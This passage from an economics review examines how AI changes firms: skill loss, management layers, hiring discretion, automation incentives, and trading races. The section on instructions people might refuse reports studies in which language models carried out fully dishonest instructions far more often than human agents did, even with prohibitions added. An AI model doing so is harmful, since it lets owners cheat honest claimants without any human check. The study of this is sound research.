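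Such a firm engages its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to train to a useful level. When workers can move between employers and wages are standardised, firms may instead compete by offering jobs that build skill. This favours the more skilled workers, for whom extra skill is worth more. But mobility may also reduce a firm's investment in skills, because the firm loses some of the benefit when workers leave.

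An automated checker can displace human skill in a similar way. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses one alongside human reviewers. A more informative checker leaves fewer errors for people to find while it works, so the organisation invests less in their skill. In their numerical illustration, a more informative checker raises the share of errors detected while it works from 86.8 to 99.3 percent, and the organisation stops routine practice. When the checker first fails, people detect only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent in an organisation with a less informative checker. The gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once, but the errors missed in the meantime may already have caused harm.

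An organisation therefore cannot rely on retraining people after a failure. If training takes four periods to work and people lose a tenth of their skill each period, the organisation has to start with about 37 percent more skill than it needs. It could also tell reviewers to flag more cases. Accepting false alarms on 20 percent of correct items instead of 5 percent would raise detection at the start of the failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, but people would have to examine many more correct items.

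Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, find that a manager who fully expects the loss of skill may still choose it. In a simplified version of their model, a worker has skill S, at most 1, and uses AI for a share u of her work. Her output is

S + a × u − u²,

where a measures how much the AI contributes by itself. Her skill gradually settles at 1 − u, so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half her potential skill. If a = 1 and the manager discounts the future at 10 percent per period, with the learning rate that Caosun and Aral use in their example, he chooses u = 0.125. Output first rises from 1 to 1.11 and then falls to 0.98 as her skill declines. The early gain outweighs the small permanent loss in his calculation. If he discounts the future at 30 percent, perhaps because he expects to change jobs soon, he chooses u = 0.25. Output then starts at 1.19 and ends at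 0.94.

The worker may care about that future more than he does, because she takes her skill to her next job. Caosun and Aral call the result an augmentation trap when it leaves her worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI. They also show that where the AI's contribution depends little on the user's skill, a novice gains more than an expert by handing work over, so she practises less and falls further behind. She may end up with no skill while an experienced colleague reaches full potential.

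### The evidence on skill loss

The most direct field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

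The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational, so the fall may have happened because the doctors made less effort or the mix of patients changed. Bauer notes that other researchers have published correspondence disputing the causal interpretation, and that the paper now has a corrigendum.

Experiments have better control over who uses AI, but they mostly test people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who relied on AI while learning a new library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. Bastani and colleagues (2025), cited by Singh and colleagues, found that high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after losing access they scored below classmates who had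 never used it. Both results suggest that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but they are weaker evidence of how fast a claims handler with ten years' experience would lose one.

Aviation has a longer record with other kinds of automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Other simulator tests found that pilots who rely on automation retain their aircraft control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The second finding is more worrying for claims handlers, because their work is nearly all thinking.

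Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty, and must also pass an operating test every year. Practice is easier to measure than the skill it is supposed to preserve. But in 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator, which had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually, could not easily determine how often they did.

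An insurer could measure claims handlers' skill at catching errors by planting errors in a sample of claims and having the handlers review them with the AI system switched off. Repeating the test every few months, with different amounts of practice for different handlers, would show how quickly they lose the skill and how much practice preserves it. The evidence that Gan and Gan review does not establish either number for any profession.

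## Why owners may want fewer human managers

The insurer's claims handlers have managers, who answer their hardest questions, hire new handlers and report to the owners. An owner might want fewer managers for four reasons. AI may solve the problems that handlers used to bring to managers. Managers may use their discretion badly. They may earn more than the insurer needs to pay for the work. They can also refuse a dishonest instruction, or remember who gave it. The first reason is the least straightforward, because in the standard economic model some kinds of AI increase the number of human managers.

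### Managers as solvers of exceptional problems

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modeled the firm as a knowledge hierarchy. Workers attempt every problem first, solve the ones they can, and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable colleague called a solver. This keeps the most knowledgeable people away from routine work. The model is about tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience and can't write down as rules. If the insurer's managers could write down everything they know about water damage, the handlers would look it up instead of asking.

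The number of handlers that one manager can supervise, her span of control, depends on how often they ask. Let z be the share of claims that a handler can settle alone, and t the time a question takes the manager, as a fraction of the time a handler spends on a claim. The span is then

n = 1 / (t × (1 − z)).

Suppose a handler spends an hour on each claim, and the manager spends half an hour helping with each claim the handler can't settle alone. If handlers settle 60 percent of claims alone, she can supervise five of them. She can supervise ten if they settle 80 percent alone, and 20 if they settle 90 percent. An insurer with 100 handlers who settle 80 percent of claims alone therefore needs ten managers.

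Suppose an AI system takes over the 80 percent of claims that handlers never ask about. Only 20 handlers remain, but they ask about every claim, so a manager can supervise only two of them and the insurer still needs ten managers. It needs fewer managers only if they get fewer questions. If a second system answered half of the questions, five managers would be enough.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. All the agents have the same knowledge, and like a person with that knowledge, each can attempt problems as a worker, answer questions as a solver, or work alone as an independent producer. There are more agents than people have time to work with, so some agents work alone, and competition makes the rent of an agent equal to what it produces alone. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker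 before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver.

In the main example, people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a question takes half as long as an attempt to solve a problem. Before AI, the least knowledgeable 76 percent of people are workers and the other 24 percent are solvers. The table gives incomes as multiples of the value of one solved problem.

| | No AI | Basic AI (solves 42.5% alone) | Advanced AI (solves 85% alone) |
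|---|---|---|---|
| Span of the most knowledgeable person | 8.5 people | 3.5 agents | 13.3 agents |
| Income of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Income of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

With basic AI, the most knowledgeable person supervises fewer workers, because AI agents leave her more problems to solve than the people who used to work for her did. She still earns more, because each agent costs 0.425, while each of those people cost about 0.81. Cheap workers raise the demand for solvers, so the most knowledgeable human workers become solvers and the number of human managers rises.

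Advanced AI has the opposite effect. It answers the questions of the least knowledgeable workers at low cost, so the least knowledgeable human solvers go back to routine work. Fewer human managers remain, and each supervises more workers. In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) find that basic AI makes firms smaller and less decentralized, while advanced AI makes them larger and more decentralized. In another 2024 version, they find that advanced AI may create firms that produce more than any firm did before, with a single human solver supervising AI workers.

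The result also depends on whether AI can work autonomously. If technical limits or regulation restrict it to giving advice, it can't compete with workers but can still compete with their managers. As Ide and Talamàs point out in the earlier version, an AI assistant that helps workers solve problems automates the work of human solvers. Spare computing power then has no other use, so advice is free, and the least knowledgeable person in the example earns 0.85 with advanced AI instead of 0.43. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI. A rule that lets AI advise the insurer's handlers but not decide claims might therefore protect the handlers at their managers' expense.

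Owners gain nothing from this in the model, because competition passes the savings on to employees and to whoever owns the computing power. An insurer that reorganises before its rivals could keep some of the savings for a while. The model also ranks everybody, including the AI, on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. A system might recognise a forged invoice that a manager would miss, while the manager recognises an old ceiling stain that the system would miss. Neither is more knowledgeable overall, and some claims need both. A hierarchy is then more valuable because it combines the two kinds of knowledge, so a system that can answer most of a manager's questions might still not replace her.

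### What has happened to management layers

Other models predict flatter firms more directly. In Banerjee and Singh's model, a firm that can choose its number of layers again after AI replaces some of its staff keeps the same number or fewer. If it removes a layer but still needs the same amount of work done, the remaining managers must each supervise more people on average. For example, if every manager supervises ten people, 1,000 handlers need 111 managers at three levels. With two levels, managers must supervise about 32 people each on average, and the firm needs only about 33 managers.

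*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models a limit on how far AI can reduce the need for managers. AI reduces the time spent on routine supervision, such as collecting progress reports, but each worker still takes up some minimum amount of a manager's time. If that minimum is 2 percent per handler, however good the software, no manager can supervise more than 50 handlers, and an insurer with 100 handlers needs at least two managers. The paper assumes such minimums and doesn't measure them, so it can't predict how flat a particular firm will become.

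Limited evidence suggests that firms become flatter when they adopt AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* cites a study of more than 3,100 firms in which public firms reduced their management layers after adopting AI. It also cites Babina and colleagues (2023), who found that firms investing in AI became flatter, with proportionally fewer mid-level and senior employees. In both studies, firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been cutting layers anyway to save money.

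Job advertisements show a different pattern. Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues (2024), who found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell and those for executives and other highly knowledgeable staff rose. This is closer to what the model predicts for basic AI. Anecdotes from professional firms also fit that prediction. In a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, AI had taken over document review and junior lawyers had moved to legal analysis and client contact. In investment banks, senior partners had become more distant from junior analysts. Both sets of findings could be true if firms want fewer people in the middle and more at the top. The findings could also differ because they reflect different kinds of AI, since firms were not yet using many agents in 2023.

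### Managers who misuse their discretion

Owners can't foresee everything, so they give managers discretion. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan 2026) gives the example of a manager who buys raw materials. If the owners fixed the price in advance, she would miss a bargain when the market fell. If they told her to buy at the lowest price, she might have to use a supplier whose materials were poor or whose workers were about to strike. According to Fagan, delegation becomes less valuable when owners can compute the best decision themselves or have a machine do so continuously.

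Discretion also hurts owners when managers use it to follow their own preferences or mistaken beliefs. An owner usually can't tell whether a manager has done this. A manager who hires somebody with a poor test score may have noticed something good about the applicant in the interview, or she may just have liked him.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found a way to distinguish the two on average. They studied 15 firms that hired people for similar low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test at different times in different places. An algorithm used each applicant's answers to score them green (48 percent of applicants), yellow (32 percent) or red (20 percent). The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the scores but still let them hire whom they preferred. The data from after the test was introduced cover 400,000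 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. This mattered to the firms because half of new workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Workers who scored green stayed 12 days longer than those who scored yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those who scored red. Workers also stayed substantially longer if the firm hired them after introducing the test, so the scores contained useful information.

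Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired someone with a yellow score when an applicant with a green one was available, or someone with a red score when a yellow or green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. At the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, they should have ended up with better workers than managers who always followed the scores.

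This is good evidence that many managers overruled the test because of bias or error, but weaker evidence for taking the decision away from them. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) summarises the study as finding that test scores identify workers who will stay longer better than managers' discretion does, but Hoffman and colleagues did not compare managers who had discretion with others who had none. Some exceptions may have been wise even if the average one was not. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one turned down the job would seem to have made an exception. A more cautious owner could let managers make a few exceptions, record how they turn out, and allow more to managers whose exceptions do well.

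Owners can also automate the collection of information and leave the decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the firm was PSG Global Solutions and the 48 postings were for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that 67,056 of 70,884 applications were eligible. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned the eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, one with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. The main comparison uses the 53,660 applications assigned to an AI or human interviewer without a choice.

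In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews along with a standardised test and made the hiring decisions. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews increased job offers by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17 percent, measured among all applicants. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Since starts and 30-day retention rose by nearly the same percentage, people who started the job were about as likely to last a month whether AI or a human had interviewed them. The AI interviews therefore seem to have helped recruiters find more suitable people, but not people who stayed longer. Thirty days is too short to show much about the quality of a hire.

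eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes. The AI interviews could still save recruiters time. For illustration, if a recruiter spends 20 minutes on an interview and five reviewing it, but only ten reviewing an AI interview, her time per applicant falls from 25 minutes to ten. She could then handle two and a half times as many applicants, so the firm might need fewer recruiters even though people still made every decision.

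*Better Together* (2025) suggests one way an AI interview adds information. In one of its experiments, about 21 percent of the applicants who completed an AI interview had listed a required programming skill that the AI then rated at the lowest possible level. A recruiter with only the résumé would not have known this. The paper doesn't measure how well the recruits later worked or how long they stayed.

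Neither of the larger studies tested a system that hires people by itself. Hoffman and colleagues give owners a reason to limit managers' discretion, whereas Jabarian and Henkel show that owners can gain from AI without limiting it. To find out whether managers still add anything after a good AI interview, a firm would have to let the system make a random share of the hiring decisions, then compare how long its hires and the managers' hires stayed and how well they performed.

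### Pay above what the work requires

An owner may also want to replace people who do their jobs well, because those people may earn a rent, meaning more than they could earn elsewhere. A union may have negotiated the rent, or the firm may pay it because it can't watch them work, as with the insurer's bonus for checking. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms automate jobs with high rents first, because an employer compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, not with what the worker could earn elsewhere.

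Suppose the insurer can buy one system that would do the work of either of two handlers equally well for $30 per claim. It pays the first handler $40 per claim, but she could earn only $25 for the same time elsewhere. It pays the second $36, which he could also earn elsewhere. The insurer replaces the first handler because that saves $10 instead of $6. But she loses $15, so she and the insurer together are $5 worse off per claim. Replacing the second handler would have saved the insurer $6 and cost him nothing. If pay elsewhere reflects what people produce there, the insurer's more profitable choice lowers total output, while replacing the second handler would have raised it.

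Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1980 and 2016, the inefficient loss of rents offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. Their estimate covers workers in general, in a period before firms had AI that could do much managerial work. Managers may be an attractive target for automation because owners can't easily observe their effort and may pay a premium to secure it. But high pay alone doesn't prove that managers earn a rent, since other firms might pay as much for their skills.

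Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, isolate this motive by assuming that AI is no cheaper or more productive than a person who makes an effort. Its only advantage is that it never shirks, so the firm doesn't have to pay it a rent. They model a team whose members work in sequence. The firm sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and pays each person a bonus if it does. Each person can see whether the one before made an effort, and shirks if they didn't. One person's shirking therefore makes everybody after them shirk too, and the fear of this keeps people working. The bonus that a person needs is

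cost of effort / (chance of success if all work − chance of success if this person shirks).

Suppose three people work in turn on a project, and working costs each of them $1,000. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if all three work, 0.4 if two do, 0.2 if one does and 0.1 if nobody does. If the first person shirks, the others follow and the probability falls to 0.1, whereas it falls only to 0.4 if the last person shirks. The last person therefore has the most reason to shirk and needs the largest bonus. The table shows expected pay per project.

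| Who is replaced | First person | Middle person | Last person | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,143 | $1,333 | $2,000 | – | $4,476 |
| First | – | $1,333 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $4,333 |
| Middle | $2,000 | – | $2,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Last | $1,333 | $2,000 | – | $1,000 | $4,333 |

Replacing the last person with AI eliminates $1,000 in pay but saves the owner only $143, because the other two then need larger bonuses to keep working. Their bonuses must rise because the AI works whatever happens before it, so shirking by either of them does less damage. Replacing the middle person is worse for the owner than replacing nobody, because the AI then separates the first person from the last, and neither has to worry about how the other will respond.

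Cheng and colleagues find that the firm does best by replacing people at random, for example by using AI on some projects and not on others. With three people, it never replaces the middle person, and the last is at least as likely to be replaced as the first. In the example, the best plan is to replace the last person on about 55 percent of projects and the first on the other 45 percent, at a cost of $4,266. The people who keep their work often earn more than before, so average pay rises and the gap between the team's highest and lowest pay narrows. In some cases, the firm leaves part of its AI capacity unused so that people can't be sure whether anybody has been replaced.

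Nobody supervises anybody in this model, so the middle person isn't a middle manager. A variant has one central worker who passes information between the others, which is closer to a manager's position, and the firm never replaces that worker either. This suggests that an owner should be most careful about removing managers who know what several other people are doing. But the result depends on people watching each other and shirking together, so it matters much less at an insurer where handlers work on separate claims and the firm can judge each handler's results.

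### Instructions that people might refuse

The owner of a dishonest insurer has another reason to prefer a machine, because fewer people would need to know about the dishonesty. To refuse honest claims on purpose with human staff, the owner would have to tell the managers, who would have to tell the claims handlers, and any of them might object or go to the regulator. If each person who knows has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent with 20 people and less than 10 percent with two.

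An owner might also get dishonest behavior without giving a dishonest instruction. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more if they reported higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and they either wrote explicit rules for what to report after each roll, chose the past data it would learn from, or set a general goal between accuracy and profit. Only 12 to 16 percent of those who set a goal kept the machine fully honest. People who had to write explicit rules cheated much less often than those who set a goal.

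In other studies, participants wrote instructions to language models or to human agents. They didn't always request more cheating from the models, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Adding specific prohibitions made the models comply less often but usually didn't stop them entirely. The models were older than those firms use in late 2026, so current rates may be higher or lower.

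The vague goal is the greater danger for the insurer. An owner who would never tell a manager to refuse honest households' claims might tell a system to reduce payments by 10 percent without asking how. A claims manager given the same target might ask which claims she should refuse, and the owner would have to answer or drop the idea. A firm that replaces her loses this check, but it could require whoever sets a target to state in writing what the system may not do to reach it. That could recover some of the protection, because the participants who had to be explicit were more honest.

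Köbis and colleagues studied people who cheated for small personal gains, not firm owners, and did not test whether owners remove managers to avoid blame. The same motive could also lead an owner who expects trouble to keep a human manager, so that someone else takes the blame. The cheapest way to do this would be to employ a manager who signs all of the system's refusals without reading them.

### What keeps managers in place

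Owners of large firms usually leave decisions about automation to managers, some of whom would lose from it. Suppose the insurer could replace five of its ten claims managers with a system that answers handlers' questions, and save $400,000 a year. The head of claims would lose $20,000 a year because her pay depends on the size of her department. The owners could easily compensate her if they knew about the savings. But they learn the system's value from a trial that she runs, and she could make the system look worse by choosing unusually hard questions.

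Even honest advice from the people affected can be wrong. The recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's study expected AI interviews to do worse than human ones. They may have feared for their jobs or sincerely overrated their own interviews. Either way, a firm that relied on their forecast would have turned down a tool that increased its hires. Similarly, the managers who overruled a hiring test in Hoffman and colleagues' study may have been protecting their own role as well as following a bias. An owner can reduce the problem by having someone outside the department run the trial and choose the cases.

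Managers don't resist all automation. One whose bonus depends on keeping costs down may be eager to replace handlers. AI would then be used for the jobs below hers, where Ide and Talamàs also expect basic AI to be used, for reasons of efficiency. So if managers keep their jobs, that doesn't show whether they are still useful or are just protecting themselves. It would help to compare owner-run firms with similar firms run by hired managers, because an owner in charge has less reason to protect other managers' jobs.

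The law also keeps people near the top. A company's directors and officers owe it duties of loyalty and care, even when a system does the work. According to Fagan, no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can fully foresee or compute. He expects firms to start with narrow routines that need no manager, which they could place in separate companies governed by detailed written instructions. His example is a newsletter that collects articles, sends them to subscribers and takes payments without human help.

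Fagan thinks owners could eventually delegate even the monitoring of such routines to machines. As that happens, he expects a corporate manager to become more like a trustee, whose main duty is to protect property rather than make business decisions. At the insurer, such a manager would look after the company's reserves and decide when to stop the claims system, but she would no longer answer questions about water damage or choose which handlers to hire. She would still need to understand claims to do this job well.

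## How competition pushes firms to automate

An insurer that has kept its claims handlers and managers may still automate once other insurers do. Competition can encourage automation because firms share customers, because the fastest firm wins the business, or because one firm's pricing algorithm changes how its rivals set prices. These three cases need separate models because they differ in who loses and in whether a firm would gain by not automating.

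### Firms that share customers

Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces spending on its own products and its rivals'. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models identical firms that charge the same price and split sales equally.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and an AI system does the same job for $25,000. Automating the job saves half the wage, so s = 0.5. A laid-off worker recovers 40 percent of her lost income from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each layoff therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.6 × 0.5 of the wage, so ℓ = 0.3. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and the cost of fitting the system to a job rises steadily from zero for the easiest to a full year's wage (k = 1) for the hardest.

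If a firm automates a share a of its jobs, and the average share across all N firms is A, the firm's profit per job changes by

s × a − ℓ × A − ½ × k × a².

When one firm automates a little more, it keeps the whole saving s. But its own choice is only 1/N of the average, so its sales fall by only ℓ/N. It stops where the next job would cost as much to fit as it brings in:

a = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and choose

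a = (s − ℓ) / k.

The table gives the results for these numbers. It compares profit with what each firm would earn if none had automated.

| Who decides | Share of jobs automated | Change in profit per job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms together | 20% | +$1,000 | $44,000 |
| Two rivals | 35% | +$438 | $39,500 |
| Three rivals | 40% | $0 | $38,000 |
| Ten rivals | 47% | −$823 | $35,900 |

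With ten rivals, owners and workers are both worse off than if the firms had stopped automating at 20 percent, and owners are worse off than with no AI at all. Even without counting the workers' losses, this is more automation than is best for the firms as a group.

A single firm can't fix this by automating less. If one of the ten cut its share from 47 to 20 percent, it would lose about $1,820 per job, while the other nine would gain $405 each, or $3,645 in total. Knowing what will happen doesn't help either, because the formula for a doesn't include rivals' choices. A firm would automate 47 percent of its jobs even if it were certain that the other nine would automate none. In this model, competition removes a reason for restraint because rivals bear most of the damage from a firm's automation, not because they push the firm to automate.

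If fitting the system costs nothing, each firm automates either all of its jobs or none. With s = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.3, ten firms would all automate every job, and each would earn $5,000 less per job than if none of the firms automated.

More productive AI makes the problem worse in the model. If the system also produces more than a worker, each firm expects to take sales from its rivals by automating further. But when all of them do so, their market shares stay equal and the extra output only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. They acknowledge that their welfare measure counts money and so leaves out what customers gain from the lower price.

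The size of the effect depends on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Half of income is far too much for insurance. If households spent 3 percent of their income on it, ℓ would be 0.018. Ten insurers deciding separately would then automate 49.8 percent of their jobs, compared with 48.2 percent if they decided together. Shared demand therefore hardly explains why an insurer replaces its handlers. The model makes more sense for all firms that sell to ordinary households, taken as a group. Each firm bears almost none of the loss it causes, but whether the group loses anything depends on where the money goes instead.

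### Whether the lost spending comes back

The wages that firms save become profits, which the owners can spend or invest. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rich owners already have most of the ordinary goods they want, so they save much of any extra income or spend it on luxuries. A firm with factories, brands and staff suited to ordinary households can't quickly switch to selling luxuries.

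The problem shrinks but doesn't disappear if owners spend some of their profits on the same firms' products. If they spend half their profits this way, ten firms behave as if there were only 5.5 of them and automate 44.5 percent of their jobs instead of 47 percent. The level that would be best for the firms jointly remains 20 percent.

Saving is a harder objection for Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas to answer. If owners save more, interest rates should fall until somebody else borrows the money and spends it. They accept that in an economy without frictions this would restore total demand. One group of firms would then lose what others gained, and there would be no waste to correct. But they argue that the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero and can't fall further, or if laid-off workers can't borrow against future earnings. Their model has only one period and no interest rate,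 so they can't derive this part of their reply from it.

The model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) does include interest rates. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital also value wealth for its own sake. The workers' share of output equals the share of tasks that firms haven't automated. If that share falls from 60 to 50 percent, output has to rise by a fifth for workers to earn as much as before. When policy doesn't respond, demand can fall so far that automation reduces every firm's sales and profits, as in the layoff trap. When the central bank keeps everybody employed, the same technology produces a boom, first through investment and later through workers' spending.

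The central bank may find this difficult. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so the bank must let prices rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump. Their model supports the mechanism in the layoff trap, but in it the outcome depends on economic policy, which the ten firms in the example could not control.

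Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) is more sceptical. It was published shortly before *The AI Layoff Trap*, in response to Citrini Research's forecast of economic collapse. It argues that new products would tempt people to spend, that the central bank could still add money to the economy, and that prices would fall if unemployment rose. AI companies also can't earn huge revenues unless somebody buys what AI produces. These points are strong evidence against an economy with limitless output and no customers, but weaker evidence against a long and costly adjustment. Marginal Revolution itself raises the concern that wealth may move to regions with energy and data centres faster than workers do.

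The evidence so far doesn't show that firms are in the trap. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them. They also note that the US personal saving rate fell to 3.6 percent in March 2026, which they consider consistent with strain on demand. But a lower saving rate means that households are spending more of their income, which could equally be a sign of confidence. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a better test, which is whether profits fall in industries that have cut costs through mass layoffs, especially industries with many small competitors. This test would still require a comparison with similar industries that had not automated, because a recession also causes layoffs and falling profits.

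### A single firm can also automate too much

In the layoff trap, a monopolist automates the amount that is best for its profits, because it bears the whole loss of sales from its layoffs. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models an economy in which one firm is the only seller and employer. Once the automation technology improves past a threshold, the firm replaces its whole workforce, which raises its profit but lowers total output.

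In a simplified example, a firm's machines and workers together produce goods worth $150 million. The workers earn $60 million, which leaves the firm $90 million. A new technology then lets the same machines run without workers but produce only $100 million. The firm switches because it keeps $10 million more, although output falls by a third. No other employer can hire the workers it dismisses. If the technology improves further, output recovers, and it passes the old level once productivity has risen by more than half.

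Barkan's result depends on a fixed stock of capital and no competition, and he doesn't claim that it describes a real economy. But it shows that neither breaking up firms nor merging them can be a general cure for over-automation from society's standpoint, because more rivals make the excess worse in the layoff trap, while the harm in Barkan's model comes from having no rivals.

### Races that a person is too slow to enter

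In some markets, a firm can't leave a decision to people because the business goes to whoever acts first. The clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges and its price rises on one. For a moment, the other still shows offers to sell at the old price. The first trader to accept those offers is almost certain to profit, at the expense of whoever was too slow to withdraw them.

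Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace trading firms' race for speed to the design of exchanges. An exchange handles orders one at a time in order of arrival. Even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and owns the same equipment, one order has to come first, so a trader can always profit from being slightly faster. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports their finding that these opportunities lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but remained just as profitable. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so human traders had already lost this race in 2005, and everything firms spent on speed afterwards was to beat other machines.

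Suppose six equally fast firms race for prizes worth $60 million a year, and each spends $8 million a year on faster connections. Each wins $10 million and keeps $2 million. If all six stopped upgrading, each would still win a sixth of the races and keep the full $10 million. But a firm that stopped alone would soon win nothing. Unlike in the layoff trap, a rival's investment here directly reduces what a firm earns if it doesn't invest.

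Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages include failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out, so they show who lost each race.

For an average share in the FTSE 100 index, they found 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money when the trade was valued a second later.

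These small sums add up because of the volume. The profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading outside the races. Investors paid an average of just over 3 basis points to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce this cost by 17 percent. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

Some of the $5 billion simply passes from slower investors to faster ones, so the figure doesn't measure waste. The waste is what firms spend to win that money, including the time of skilled engineers, and the study doesn't measure that spending. It also doesn't show that markets would be better with human traders. Aquilina and colleagues note that the move from trading floors to computers clearly reduced trading costs overall, mostly before the mid-2000s. For investors and trading firms taken together, the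 over-automation here is the effort to trade the last few microseconds faster.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, then process them together at a single price. Traders would then compete mainly on price, because arriving a microsecond earlier would rarely matter. This would reduce the waste but wouldn't return individual trading decisions to people, since a tenth of a second is too short for a person to decide anything. People would continue to write the trading programs and set their limits. To let a person review each trade, the exchange would have to collect orders for minutes.

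Speed matters less to insurers, but it can still lead them to automate some decisions. Suppose two insurers each receive 100 requests for a quote. A human underwriter takes a day and prices the risk well, so each policy earns $120 after the underwriter's pay. An AI system answers at once but prices less accurately, so each policy earns $100. If only one insurer answers at once, a third of the other's customers switch to it. The table shows what an insurer earns from its quotes.

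| | Rival uses underwriters | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer uses underwriters | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Insurer uses AI | $13,300 | $10,000 |

AI is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both insurers adopt it and earn $10,000 instead of $12,000. This is over-automation for the two insurers together, though customers who value an instant answer may gain. The pressure to adopt AI is weaker for claims, because a household with a flooded kitchen can't take its claim to another insurer.

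An insurer that uses AI wants to decide cases cheaply or quickly, whereas a company that develops AI may want to be the first to build a far more capable system. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which developers divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are more competitors, each puts a larger share into speed, which makes development faster and catastrophe more likely. A developer may continue even when it expects the race to do more harm than good, because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and might as well try to win. But if one developer can credibly commit to moving more slowly, the others slow down too. In the layoff trap, by contrast, a firm's restraint doesn't change what its rivals do. The model also suggests that when there are few developers, giving them more resources can improve safety. It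 doesn't cover how carefully an insurer will use the finished system.

### Pricing algorithms as commitments

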